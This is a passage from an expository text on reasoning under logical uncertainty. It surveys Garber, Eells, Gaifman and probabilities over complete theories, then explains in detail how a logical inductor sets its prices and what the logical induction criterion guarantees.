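Eells's main objection is that Garber misplaces the line between the logic an agent must know and the logic it may learn. The agent must be certain of every tautology built from its atomic sentences, however long. Yet it may doubt "everything that is F is F", because the calculator does not use the structure that makes this sentence true. The same formula can fall on either side of the line. If p and q are the agent's atomic sentences, it must have credence 1 in Peirce's Law from the start, but if it treats the whole law as one atomic sentence, it may have any credence in it. Similarly, if p0 to p10 are atomic, an agent with credence 0.99 in each premise of the chain must have credence at least 0.89 in p10, yet it may have credence 0.1 in the sentence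 that the premises entail p10.

Eells concludes that the line should depend on how complex a logical fact is, but gives no measure of complexity. The number of steps in a derivation is an obvious candidate, although that number depends on the choice of rules.

### Gaifman: limited deductive resources

In Haim Gaifman's 2004 paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, an agent's probabilities have to respect the logical relations that it can establish with its limited resources, and may ignore the rest. An agent can give "the digit is 7" a probability of 1/10 because the calculation that would settle the matter is too long for it.

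Limiting the length of deductions isn't enough, for the same reason that an agent can't believe every easy consequence of its beliefs. If credence can never fall over one step of implication, it can't fall over a million steps. Gaifman therefore also restricts the sentences to which the agent gives probabilities. A long proof usually passes through sentences outside this set, so the one-step rule can't be applied all the way from the premises to the conclusion.

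The agent's deductions still allow many different credences. For example, they don't rule out credence 0.9 in "the digit is 7" if the other nine digits share the remaining 0.1. To explain why 1/10 is better, we need to go beyond deduction and use evidence about how often 7 turns up among the digits the agent has already computed.

### Spreading probability over complete theories

Another approach keeps coherence and gives a probability to every sentence of arithmetic at once. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, proves some sentences, refutes others (proves their negations), and, as Kurt Gödel showed, leaves some undecided. A complete extension of PA is a consistent set of sentences that includes all of PA's theorems and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Any coherent assignment that gives PA's theorems probability 1 amounts to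 a probability distribution over these extensions. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the extensions that contain it.

An agent with such a distribution learns a new sentence by conditioning. It discards every extension that doesn't contain the sentence and scales up the weights of the rest. Yuan gives the example of an agent that believes PA and then comes to believe that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. The agent discards the extensions in which PA is inconsistent, and its other credences may change. But when the agent proves a theorem of PA, it has nothing to discard, because every extension already contains the theorem.

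One could try to make proofs informative by starting with a larger set of theories, including some in which PA's axioms are false, and then conditioning on the sentences of arithmetic as the agent proves them. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) studies starting probabilities for a richer language. It shows that some of them satisfy a list of requirements, and explains when one can extend beliefs about finitely many sentences to all the others.

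However, every proof uses only finitely many axioms. Once the agent has conditioned on the axioms needed to prove what the 10^100th digit of π is, its credence in "the digit is 7" is 1 or 0 even if no one has calculated the digit, just as if it had been certain of the axioms from the start.

### Why no program can compute these probabilities

Such a distribution might still be a useful ideal if a slow program could compute it. To compute a probability, a program must take any sentence and any margin of error and return a number within that margin. Here is an argument that no program can do this for all sentences of arithmetic, assuming that PA is consistent:

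1. Suppose a program computes a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence PA refutes.
2. Use it to build a program D. Given a sentence, D computes the probability to within 1/4, then answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. D always answers. Its answer is "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, and it may be either for an undecided sentence.
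3. Write a program M that has access to its own code, which a standard technique makes possible. M forms the sentence "M outputs 0" and runs D on it. If D answers "yes", M outputs 1. If D answers "no", M outputs 0.
4. Suppose D answers "yes". Then M outputs 1. PA can verify any computation that finishes, so it refutes "M outputs 0". By line 2, D must answer "no".
5. Suppose D answers "no". Then M outputs 0, and PA proves "M outputs 0". By line 2, D must answer "yes".
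6. Both answers lead to a contradiction, so D can't exist, and neither can the program in line 1.

The theorems and the refutable sentences of PA are computably inseparable. This means that no program can sort all sentences into two sets, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other, no matter how it sorts the undecided sentences. The argument uses only one part of coherence, that theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0.

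The difficulty is that one program has to deal with every sentence. Sentences about the digits of π alone would be easy to deal with, since a simple program can calculate any digit if it runs for long enough.

Starting from pure logic instead of PA doesn't avoid the problem. Robinson arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA, is strong enough for lines 4 and 5. It has finitely many axioms, so we can join them into a single sentence q. Suppose a program computed a coherent distribution over all logically consistent complete theories and gave q a probability above 0. Then we could compute P(A and q)/P(q) for every sentence A. This ratio is 1 for every theorem of Robinson arithmetic and 0 for every sentence it refutes, and the argument shows that no program can compute such a function. The program could give q probability 0, but then the agent could never come to accept arithmetic by conditioning.

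### The 2026 results on Putnam's program

Inductive logic measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by giving probabilities to sentences. In 1956 the philosopher Hilary Putnam set the goal of doing this for a language rich enough for science, which must at least include arithmetic. He also thought of an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine", so the probabilities should be accessible. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take full accessibility to mean that a program can compute the probabilities, and they prove that this conflicts with the requirement of a rich language.

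Mercier and colleagues begin with a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It interprets arithmetic as being about the ordinary natural numbers and gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can compute it. Such a formula would also define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Gaifman and Snir knew of the difficulty and required definability only for simple sentences about empirical matters. Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic in the language.

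Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. This condition requires certainty about sentences that can't be proved. For example, PA proves of each number that it doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in PA. The condition then makes the agent certain that no number does, and so certain that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. Mercier and colleagues prove that anyone who accepts PA and the Gaifman condition must give every arithmetical truth probability 1 and every arithmetical falsehood probability 0. They also show that the condition follows automatically if every possible case contains only the ordinary numbers.

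They therefore drop the condition and require only that probabilities respect what PA proves. Some such assignments are computable in the limit, meaning that for each sentence a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the correct probability, though the program may never be able to tell how close it has come.

To build an assignment of probabilities, we go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless Peano arithmetic and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case we accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. A program can't always tell whether a refutation exists, but it can assume there is none until it finds one, and then correct its guesses. Averaging several assignments built this way gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

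Mercier and colleagues then prove that this is the best one can do, because no assignment that respects what PA proves is computable. Their proof doesn't depend on the program M. If a program could compute the probabilities, it could go through the sentences in order, choosing "true" or "false" for each so that all its choices so far had a joint probability above 0. Together, the choices would form a computable complete extension of PA, and Gödel's work shows that there isn't one. A program that only approaches each probability from below can't exist either. It would approach the probabilities of both A and not-A from below, and since these add up to 1, it would also give upper bounds for A, which would make the probability of A computable.

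Mercier and colleagues regard probabilities that are computable only in the limit as useless to finite beings. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve, and no such guarantee is possible here in general. If a program could tell us, for each sentence and margin, how long to wait before the guesses stayed within that margin, we could compute the probabilities by waiting that long, but they are not computable. Mercier and colleagues suggest giving up the requirement that agents be certain of all theorems, perhaps by using impossible worlds. An agent would then need to be certain of B only given both A and "A implies B", which is close to Garber's condition.

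### Computable each day, coherent in the limit

A computable agent can't have coherent credences that give every theorem probability 1, but it can approach them. Each day, a program calculates a probability for every sentence. These probabilities may be incoherent, but each sentence's probability converges over time, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list both computability and coherence in the limit among their requirements for reasoning under logical uncertainty in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

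These two requirements are not enough to make an agent's prices reasonable in the meantime. The procedure that accepts each sentence until it finds a refutation satisfies both. Given the ten sentences "the 10^100th digit of π is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on, it would normally assign price 1 to whichever came first in its list until a calculation refuted it. We would expect that sentence to be false nine times out of ten.

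Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also require that no efficient betting strategy can exploit the prices for unlimited gain at limited risk, the condition that defines a logical inductor. Like Hacking, they weaken the bookie, but they limit its computing time instead of restricting it to what the agent knows, so an agent can't satisfy the condition just by failing to notice that its prices are incoherent.

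## How a logical inductor sets its prices

*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on which the 2017 article by Garrabrant and colleagues is based, precisely defines a logical inductor and presents an algorithm that satisfies the definition. The algorithm takes as input a deductive process, which releases proved sentences day by day, and a list of traders, which are efficient programs that bet on sentences. Each day, the algorithm outputs prices between 0 and 1 for finitely many sentences and gives every other sentence a price of 0.

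The prices work like the odds in a Dutch book argument. Each day the reasoner offers to buy or sell shares, or fractions of shares, in any sentence at the price it has set. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A "day" is a round of calculation and may take any amount of real time.

### The theorem list and the plausible worlds

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the paper's main example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters, so the process works like a proof search whose length limit rises by one each day. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, contrasts logical induction with programs that search for proofs within a fixed budget and assign no prices to statements they haven't reached.

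Here, a world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and "if… then". It need not be consistent with arithmetic. The truth tables treat a sentence that begins with "every" or "some" as a single unit, much as Garber's method treats its atomic sentences. A plausible world can therefore make "every number is less than 5" true and "7 is less than 5" false, until the process releases the axiom that connects them. It can also make both "the 10^100th digit of π is 7" and "the 10^100th digit of π is 8" true, until the process releases enough arithmetic to rule this out.

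If the process has released the eleven premises of the chain, p10 is true in every plausible world, even though proving it takes ten uses of modus ponens. Peirce's Law is true in every plausible world from the first day. But the reasoner's prices don't have to reflect either fact immediately. The reasoner could price p10 at 0.3 on the day the process releases the last premise. The plausible worlds determine what a trader's shares could be worth, and the reasoner is penalised for ignoring them only if traders can keep profiting from its mistake.

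### What a trader's holdings are worth

In a given world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash plus $1 for each share it owns in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each share in a true sentence that it sold without owning. Its cash is negative if it has spent more than it has received.

Suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. If the process has released nothing about either sentence, the trader's net worth is between −$5, if both are false, and $15, if both are true. When the process releases "φ or ψ", the worlds in which both are false are no longer plausible, and the lowest possible net worth rises to $5. The trader has made a profit even if PA can't prove either sentence.

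A simpler market would pay $1 for a share only when the process proves the sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that traders would then be betting on whether sentences are provable. If PA can't prove or refute a sentence, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless. A logical inductor instead values shares in every plausible world. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in each, so their prices can add up to 1.

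### The criterion

Let T₁, T₂, … be a trader's trades on each day, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the worth in world W of everything it holds after day n. Consider the set of all its possible worths, on every day and in every world plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W is plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the prices if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A trader is efficiently computable if its program writes the order for day n in a number of steps bounded by some polynomial in n, such as n³.

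The logical induction criterion rules out unlimited gain at limited risk, with both measured by what the trader's holdings could be worth. An ordinary Dutch book needs only one set of bets that is certain to win. Under the criterion, a trader that buys one share in Peirce's Law at 90 cents is certain to gain 10 cents, but this isn't exploitation because the gain stops there. A logical inductor can therefore lose money to a Dutch book on any particular day.

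A trader doesn't exploit the market if its possible losses are unlimited, even if its possible winnings are too. Suppose a trader pays 10 cents each day for a share in a new sentence about a remote digit of π, and the process settles none of these sentences. After 1,000 days the trader may have lost up to $100 or gained up to $900, and both limits keep growing.

A trader can exploit the prices with winnings that are possible but never paid. Suppose the price of a sentence that PA can't refute falls towards 0. The trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, acquiring an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. The process never refutes the sentence, so every day the sentence is true in some plausible world, and the trader's worth there grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the prices, even if PA never proves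 the sentence and the shares never pay. Counting possible winnings keeps the reasoner from becoming certain that an unsettled sentence is false, though it may seem odd to anyone who thinks of a price only as a forecast of what the process will prove.

### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

A trader's order for shares of φ is a formula that calculates the number of shares from that day's prices and the prices of earlier days. The formula can use addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by a number below 1. These operations are all continuous, so a small enough change in price makes only a small change in the number of shares ordered.

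The criterion needs this restriction because of sentences like "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", which can be written for each n using a technique due to Gödel. Without it, a trader could buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and the trader gains 60 cents. If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is false and the trader keeps the 70 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price.

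The price on day n is the result of a finite calculation, so the process eventually settles the sentence. The trader can wait until then before it bets on another sentence of the same kind. It never has more than one bet open, so its possible losses stay below $1 while its winnings grow without limit. If traders could place orders like this, no prices would satisfy the criterion.

A continuous trader can only approximate the rule. For example, it might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually in between, ordering nothing at exactly 50 cents. The sentence is false at that price, but the trader has no bet on it. *Logical Induction* interprets the continuity restriction as limited precision, because a trader sees the prices but can't react sharply to tiny differences between them.

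### Giving each trader a budget

The algorithm needs a list that contains every efficient trader. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the paper lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, which includes every efficient trader. On day n, the algorithm runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order in that time, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, that trader orders nothing. Trader k starts trading on day k, so the algorithm runs only finitely many traders each day.

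Some of these traders would take unlimited risks, so a routine called Budgeter limits what each can lose. For a budget of b dollars, it calculates how much the trader has left in each plausible world and how much the new order could lose there. If the order could lose more than the trader has left, Budgeter shrinks it until it can't. For example, suppose a trader with a $5 budget has already lost $3 in some plausible world, and its new order would lose another $4 there. Budgeter halves the order, so that the loss is at most the remaining $2. If the trader's orders would have lost the whole budget in some plausible world without any shrinking, Budgeter stops that copy of the trader for good.

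No one knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs, so the algorithm runs a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget.

### Pooling the traders

A second routine, TradingFirm, pools all the copies by multiplying the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adding them together. For example, the third trader's copy with a $5 budget has weight 2^(−8), or 1/256. The weights shrink fast enough that the pool can never lose more than $2 in total, even though it contains infinitely many copies. The infinite sum is also computable, because on any given day all copies of a trader whose budgets are large enough place the same order.

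If any efficient trader exploits the prices, so does the pool. The trader's possible losses have a limit, so a copy whose budget exceeds that limit makes the same trades. If that copy's possible worth grows without limit, so does 1/256 of it, and the other copies can reduce the total by at most $2. The algorithm therefore only has to stop the pool from exploiting the prices to stop every efficient trader from doing so.

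### Finding prices at which the pool can't win

The third routine, MarketMaker, sets the day's prices. It receives the pool's order as a formula, so it can compute the order at any prices. Suppose only two traders trade φ. At price p, one orders 0.8 − p shares and the other orders 2 × (0.5 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they order 1.8 − 3p shares, which is zero at a price of 0.6. At that price the first trader buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2, so the pool's holdings don't change and it gains nothing whether φ is true or false.

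With many sentences, the pool's order for one may depend on the prices of others, so MarketMaker needs a more general method. The method uses a rule for adjusting any list of prices for the sentences in the pool's order. The rule adds to each price the number of shares of that sentence the pool would order at the listed prices, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged.

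With such a list of prices, the pool can buy shares in a sentence only if the sentence's price is already 1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise the price. Likewise, the pool can sell only at price 0. A share is always worth between $0 and $1, so the pool can't gain in any world by buying at $1 or selling at $0. A trader that buys φ at any price can push the price up to 1, but it then pays $1 for each share.

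The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds an approximation at which the pool would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. This limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, so the pool's total gain never reaches $1. Since the pool's worth can't grow without limit, the pool doesn't exploit the prices, and therefore no efficient trader does.

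The algorithm repeats two steps each day. The pool's traders use past prices to choose an order for that day's trading, and MarketMaker then finds prices at which that order can make little or no profit.

MarketMaker does not use the deductive process. It protects the reasoner against every assignment of true and false to the sentences, including assignments that break the truth tables. The algorithm uses the theorem list only to set the traders' budgets. When the process releases a sentence, some worlds stop being plausible. Traders that had bet correctly can no longer lose in those worlds, so they can place larger orders. Traders can also calculate part of the theorem list themselves. But a sentence that no trader mentions has price 0 even after the process has proved it.

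### Example: φ and ¬φ at prices that add up to 0.8

Suppose that day after day the price of φ is 0.5 and the price of ¬φ is 0.3. A trader buys one share of each for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 20 cents:

| Day | Total spent | Total worth of the shares | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 | $1 | $0.20 |
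| 10 | $8 | $10 | $2 |
| 100 | $80 | $100 | $20 |

The trader's worth is never negative and has no upper limit, so it exploits the prices. It does this without using the deductive process or the meaning of φ. Its order must also vary continuously with the prices, so it might buy a whole pair when they add up to 0.9 or less, and gradually less as the sum approaches 1.

To see how the algorithm stops this, suppose the trader is tenth in the list. It never risks a loss, so Budgeter doesn't change any of its copies, and their weights add up to 2^(−10), or 1/1,024. The pool is always worth less than $1 and the other traders can lose at most $2 in total, so 1/1,024 of this trader's winnings is at most $3. It can therefore win at most $3,072, and the prices can add up to 0.8 on at most 15,360 days after it starts trading. For the hundredth trader in the list, the same calculation gives about 2 ×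 10^31 days, so the guarantee can be extremely weak in practice.

The winnings come mostly from other traders in the pool. When φ has a price strictly between 0 and 1, the pool's buy and sell orders for it nearly cancel, so if one trader buys φ, others must be selling it. Traders whose orders hold the two prices down are selling pairs worth $1 for 80 cents and eventually run out of budget.

This trader only makes the two prices add up to 1, so it has no effect on whether they are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.1 and 0.9. If φ is "the 10^100th digit of π is 7", other traders have to move the prices to 0.1 and 0.9, such as one that bets according to how often 7 has appeared among the digits settled so far.

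### Example: buying a family of sentences early

The second trader bets on sentences the process hasn't reached. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a program F that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. The sentence "F(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for any particular n, and PA can prove it by running F on n, but F takes longer and longer as n grows. Suppose the process releases the nth sentence on day n², and the reasoner always prices it at 60 cents on day n.

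The trader buys one share, waits until the process releases that sentence, and then buys a share in the sentence whose number matches the current day. It buys sentence 2 on day 2 and sees its proof on day 4, when it buys sentence 4, and so on:

| Day | Sentence released | Sentence bought | Lowest possible worth | Highest possible worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 2 | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
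| 16 | 4 | 16 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 256 | 16 | 256 | $0.60 | $1.60 |
| 65,536 | 256 | 65,536 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

The table includes only the sentences that the trader buys. The trader never risks more than 60 cents, and each proof adds 40 cents to its worth. The gains come more and more slowly (the process won't release the last sentence in the table until day 4,294,967,296), but they have no limit. This trader therefore exploits the prices too, so a logical inductor can't keep them at 60 cents. The price of each new member of the family has to approach $1 by the day the trader would buy it, long before the proof appears.

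The trader in the paper's proof also has limited time each day, so it may not be able to check whether the process has already released its sentence. It searches for a limited number of steps and treats the sentence as unsettled if it finds nothing. This delays its next purchase but doesn't reduce the profit on each one.

The list also contains traders that guess wrongly, such as one that buys "F(n) is 0" for every n. Suppose these sentences also cost 60 cents and the ones it buys are all false. A copy with a $1 budget loses 60 cents on its first share, so Budgeter cuts its second order to two-thirds of a share, which costs the remaining 40 cents. The copy loses that too and has nothing left to trade with. Copies with larger budgets last longer but carry less weight in the pool.

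The algorithm tries every efficient betting rule, and the deductive process determines which of them win. It doesn't prove that F always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and it can't tell in advance which families are reliable. *Logical Induction* illustrates this by replacing the sentences with numbers. The algorithm would then receive only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", and would still develop accurate prices for all the numbered sentences.

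### Where the computing limits come in

The deductive process can release only finitely many sentences each day. If it releases them more slowly, traders wait longer for their bets to pay out, but the criterion still applies. In the second example, if the process released the nth sentence on day 2ⁿ instead of day n², the trader would still gain 40 cents with each proof, only later.

Traders have limited time to write an order, but the limit doesn't cover the time needed to find out whether the sentence is true. The second trader can quickly write down "F(65,536) is 0, 1 or 2", even if computing F(65,536) would take a very long time.

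The reasoner must finish each day's calculation, but unlike the traders it has no limit on how long that takes. Over a theory like PA, it must in fact take longer than any trader. Suppose it could calculate its prices for day n in polynomial time. Then a trader could do the same calculation and learn the price of the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents" before writing its order. It would buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. The order would be a fixed number, not a function of the prices, so it would be continuous, and the trader would gain at least 50 cents each time.

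The algorithm in *Logical Induction* is far slower than that. To check a list of prices, it must consider every combination of true and false for the sentences in the pool's order. A hundred sentences have about 10^30 combinations, and the algorithm may have to check a huge number of price lists before it finds a suitable one. The paper doesn't propose it for practical use. If its list of traders contained only those that run in linear time (time proportional to n), the algorithm would be faster, but its prices could miss patterns that take longer to detect.

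## What logical inductors are guaranteed to learn, and by when

A trader exploits a reasoner's prices only if its gains can grow without limit, so the logical induction criterion restricts what the prices do over infinitely many days. The theorems in *Logical Induction* follow from this criterion, so they hold for every logical inductor whose deductive process is based on a consistent theory, whichever program calculates its prices. Most of the proofs suppose that the prices lack the property in question and then describe an efficient trader that would exploit them.

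### Every price converges

In a logical inductor, the price of each sentence converges to a limit, even if PA can neither prove nor refute the sentence. To see why, suppose the price of φ doesn't converge. Then for some two levels, say 40 cents and 60 cents, the price falls below the first and rises above the second infinitely often.

A trader would like to buy when the price is low and sell when it is high. But its orders must vary continuously with the price, and if it bought another share on every cheap day, its possible losses would have no limit. The trader in the paper's proof avoids both problems:

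1. At 40 cents or less, it buys enough to bring its holding up to one share. At 60 cents or more, it sells everything it holds.
2. Between 40 and 45 cents, it buys only part of what it would need for a whole share, and less the closer the price is to 45. Between 55 and 60 cents, it sells part of its holding, and more the closer the price is to 60. Between 45 and 55 cents, it does nothing.
3. It therefore never pays more than 45 cents per share or sells for less than 55 cents. Since it never holds more than one share, it is never down by more than 45 cents.
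4. Each time the price falls below 40 cents and later rises above 60, the trader goes from a whole share to none, and it has gained at least 10 cents in cash.
5. The price does this infinitely often, so the trader's cash grows without limit. Any share it still holds is worth at least $0 in every world, so its worth grows without limit too.

The order for day n is a formula that calculates the trader's holding from all the earlier prices. The trader can write this formula in polynomial time, so it is efficient, and it exploits the prices. No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so the price of φ must converge. The trader doesn't need to know what φ means or consult the theorem list.

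### The limits are coherent

If PA proves φ, the price of φ converges to 1. If it converged to 0.95 instead, a trader could wait until the process had released φ and the price was close to its limit, then buy a share every day and gain about 5 cents each time. Similar traders force the price of every refutable sentence to 0, and make the limiting prices of two mutually exclusive sentences add up to the limiting price of their disjunction. These conditions make the limiting prices a probability distribution over the complete extensions of PA.

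A sentence that PA can't settle has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. So if PA proves that F(n) is 0, 1 or 2 for each particular n but can't prove that this holds for all n, the price of each case tends to 1 while the price of the general statement tends to a limit below 1. This violates the Gaifman condition, which would require that limit to be 1. As *Logical Induction* notes, Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that the probabilities proposed in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, which satisfy the condition, have no computable approximation.

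For any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, the limiting probability that all the axioms are true together is above 0, even if there are infinitely many of them. An agent can therefore start from pure logic and come to accept arithmetic by conditioning. Each day it divides the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ, where ψ is the conjunction of the axioms it has adopted so far. *Logical Induction* proves that the resulting prices are a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. On a particular day the quotient can exceed 1, so the definition caps it at 1. For example, if "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 and ψ has a price of 0.01, the quotient is 12.

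### Theorems priced near 1 before their proofs appear

A logical inductor has to learn some things ahead of the theorem list, as the example of the trader that bought "F(n) is 0, 1 or 2" at 60 cents shows. Coherence in the limit doesn't require this. In general, suppose a program writes down the nth sentence of a sequence in time polynomial in n, and every sentence in the sequence is a theorem. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 1 as n grows. If every sentence is refutable, the price converges to 0.

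This holds however long the proofs are. Checking the nth sentence on day n is also arbitrary. The sentences in positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on form an efficient list of their own, so the price of sentence n² on day n must also approach 1. The reasoner keeps the pattern once it has learned it, because the largest error in the nth sentence's price on any day from n onwards shrinks to 0 as n grows.

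Garrabrant and colleagues apply the theorem to the halting problem, which asks whether a program ever stops running. Turing proved that no program can answer this for all programs. But if an efficient program lists programs that all halt, a logical inductor learns to expect each one to halt, often long before anyone could run it to the end. If the listed programs never halt, PA may be unable to prove this, so the prices of "program n halts" need not fall to 0. But for any computable function f, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" must fall to 0, because running each program for f(n) steps refutes its sentence, so the theorem covers these sentences.

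A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related before it can settle any of them. Suppose for each n we have ten sentences, one for each possible value of some remote digit of π. PA can prove that exactly one is true, so for large n, the prices of the nth group on day n must add up to nearly 1. The price of "the digit is odd" also can't stay noticeably below the price of "the digit is 7". As in Gaifman's account, though, these relations alone don't explain why each price should be about 0.1.

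### Why the price of "the digit is 7" approaches 0.1

*Logical Induction* uses a list of sentences about digits of π too remote for the reasoner to compute in time. The nth sentence is "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows extremely fast. In its usual form, Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3 for n = 4. The sentences are easy to write down because they contain the function's definition instead of the number.

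Some of the sentences are true and the rest are false, so the theorem about lists of theorems doesn't apply. The relevant theorem concerns lists that look random to an efficient trader. To define this, let tᵢ be 1 if the ith sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A selection rule gives each sentence a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means "include it" and 0 means "leave it out". The rule must be one that an efficient trader could follow, it may depend continuously on the prices, and its weights must add up to infinity, so that it never stops selecting sentences. The list is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule,

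(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n grows.

Suppose an efficient program can write down a list of sentences, each provable or refutable, and no efficient way of picking sentences from the list gives a success rate above or below p. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p.

For the digits of π, p would be 0.1. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n were 8 cents or less infinitely often. A trader could buy at those prices, reduce its orders to nothing as the price rose to 9 cents, and hold at most one share in total in sentences it hasn't yet seen settled. Its purchases are a selection rule, so about a tenth of its shares pay $1. It therefore pays at most 9 cents per share and gets back about 10 cents on average. The one-share limit also bounds its possible losses, so it exploits the prices. If the price were 12 cents or more infinitely often, a trader could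 exploit the prices by selling shares.

The conclusion that the price approaches 0.1 assumes that the digits of π look random in this sense, which the theorem does not prove. If an efficient rule could find positions where 7 was more common, the list would not be pseudorandom, and traders using that rule would push up the prices at those positions. A more general version of the theorem allows the frequency to vary from one sentence to the next.

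Each price stays near 0.1 only while the inductor cannot yet work out the digit. When the deductive process proves or disproves a sentence, its price moves to 1 or 0, though not necessarily on the same day.

### Calibration and its conditions

A reasoner is calibrated if the sentences it prices at about 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. A logical inductor is calibrated in the following sense. Take an efficient list of sentences, each of them provable or refutable, and suppose that the price of the nth sentence on day n is between 0.79 and 0.81 infinitely often. If the fraction of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to a number between 0.79 and 0.81. (The theorem smooths the edges of this interval, since traders can't react to sharp thresholds.)

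The fraction may not converge, however. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a list divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in a block are all equivalent to one statement that a certain remote digit of π is even, so they are all true or all false. A reasoner that can't compute the digits should price each sentence at 0.5. If the block of 10,000 sentences is true and the next block of 100,000 is false, then at least 90% of the sentences so far are true after the first of these blocks, and at most 10% are true after the second. The reasoner looks badly calibrated both times, although its prices were sensible. For lists like this, the theorem guarantees only that the fraction comes arbitrarily close to the right interval again and again.

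The reasoner has to price a whole block before it learns whether the first sentence in it was true. A second theorem avoids this problem by considering only sentences spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can settle each one before the reasoner has to price the next. On such a selection, the difference between the average price and the fraction of true sentences converges to 0. The theorem on pseudorandom lists also has a version for widely spaced sentences, which implies that the prices in the block example do approach 0.5 if the digits are unpredictable.

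Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A reasoner could price four obvious truths and one obvious falsehood at 0.8 each and be perfectly calibrated. *Logical Induction* proves the stronger result that no efficient rule can select sentences whose prices are consistently biased. If a rule could pick out the obvious truths, a trader could keep buying them at 80 cents each and profit indefinitely.

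### What can go wrong on any particular day

All these guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they concern what happens as the number of days grows without limit. *Logical Induction* proves that if we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. We could set every price to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first billion days. Traders would profit from the mistake, but only by a limited amount in finitely many days, and the criterion rules out only unlimited gains.

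A finite record of a reasoner's prices therefore can't show whether it is a logical inductor. A reasoner might satisfy the criterion even if it priced Peirce's Law at 0 for a billion days, and it might fail even if it priced every theorem perfectly for that long.

We might hope to calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to learn a theorem. *Logical Induction* proves that this is impossible. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and calculate a day after which the price of φ would stay within that margin of 1 if φ were a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once:

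- The first looks for a proof of φ.
- The second looks for a margin, and a day after the deadline for that margin, on which the price of φ is still too low.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ isn't a theorem, its price converges to something below 1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. So one of the searches always ends with the right answer. But no program can decide in general what PA proves, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

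This result rules out a single method that works for all sentences, but not useful deadlines for particular kinds of sentence. The theorems about logical inductors don't provide any such deadlines. For a list of provable sentences, they guarantee that the nth sentence's price on day n stays above, say, 0.99 after some day N, but they place no limit on N. For the algorithm described earlier, we can calculate limits on how long a particular mistake can last, but these can be as high as 2 × 10^31 days.

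### What is known about running time

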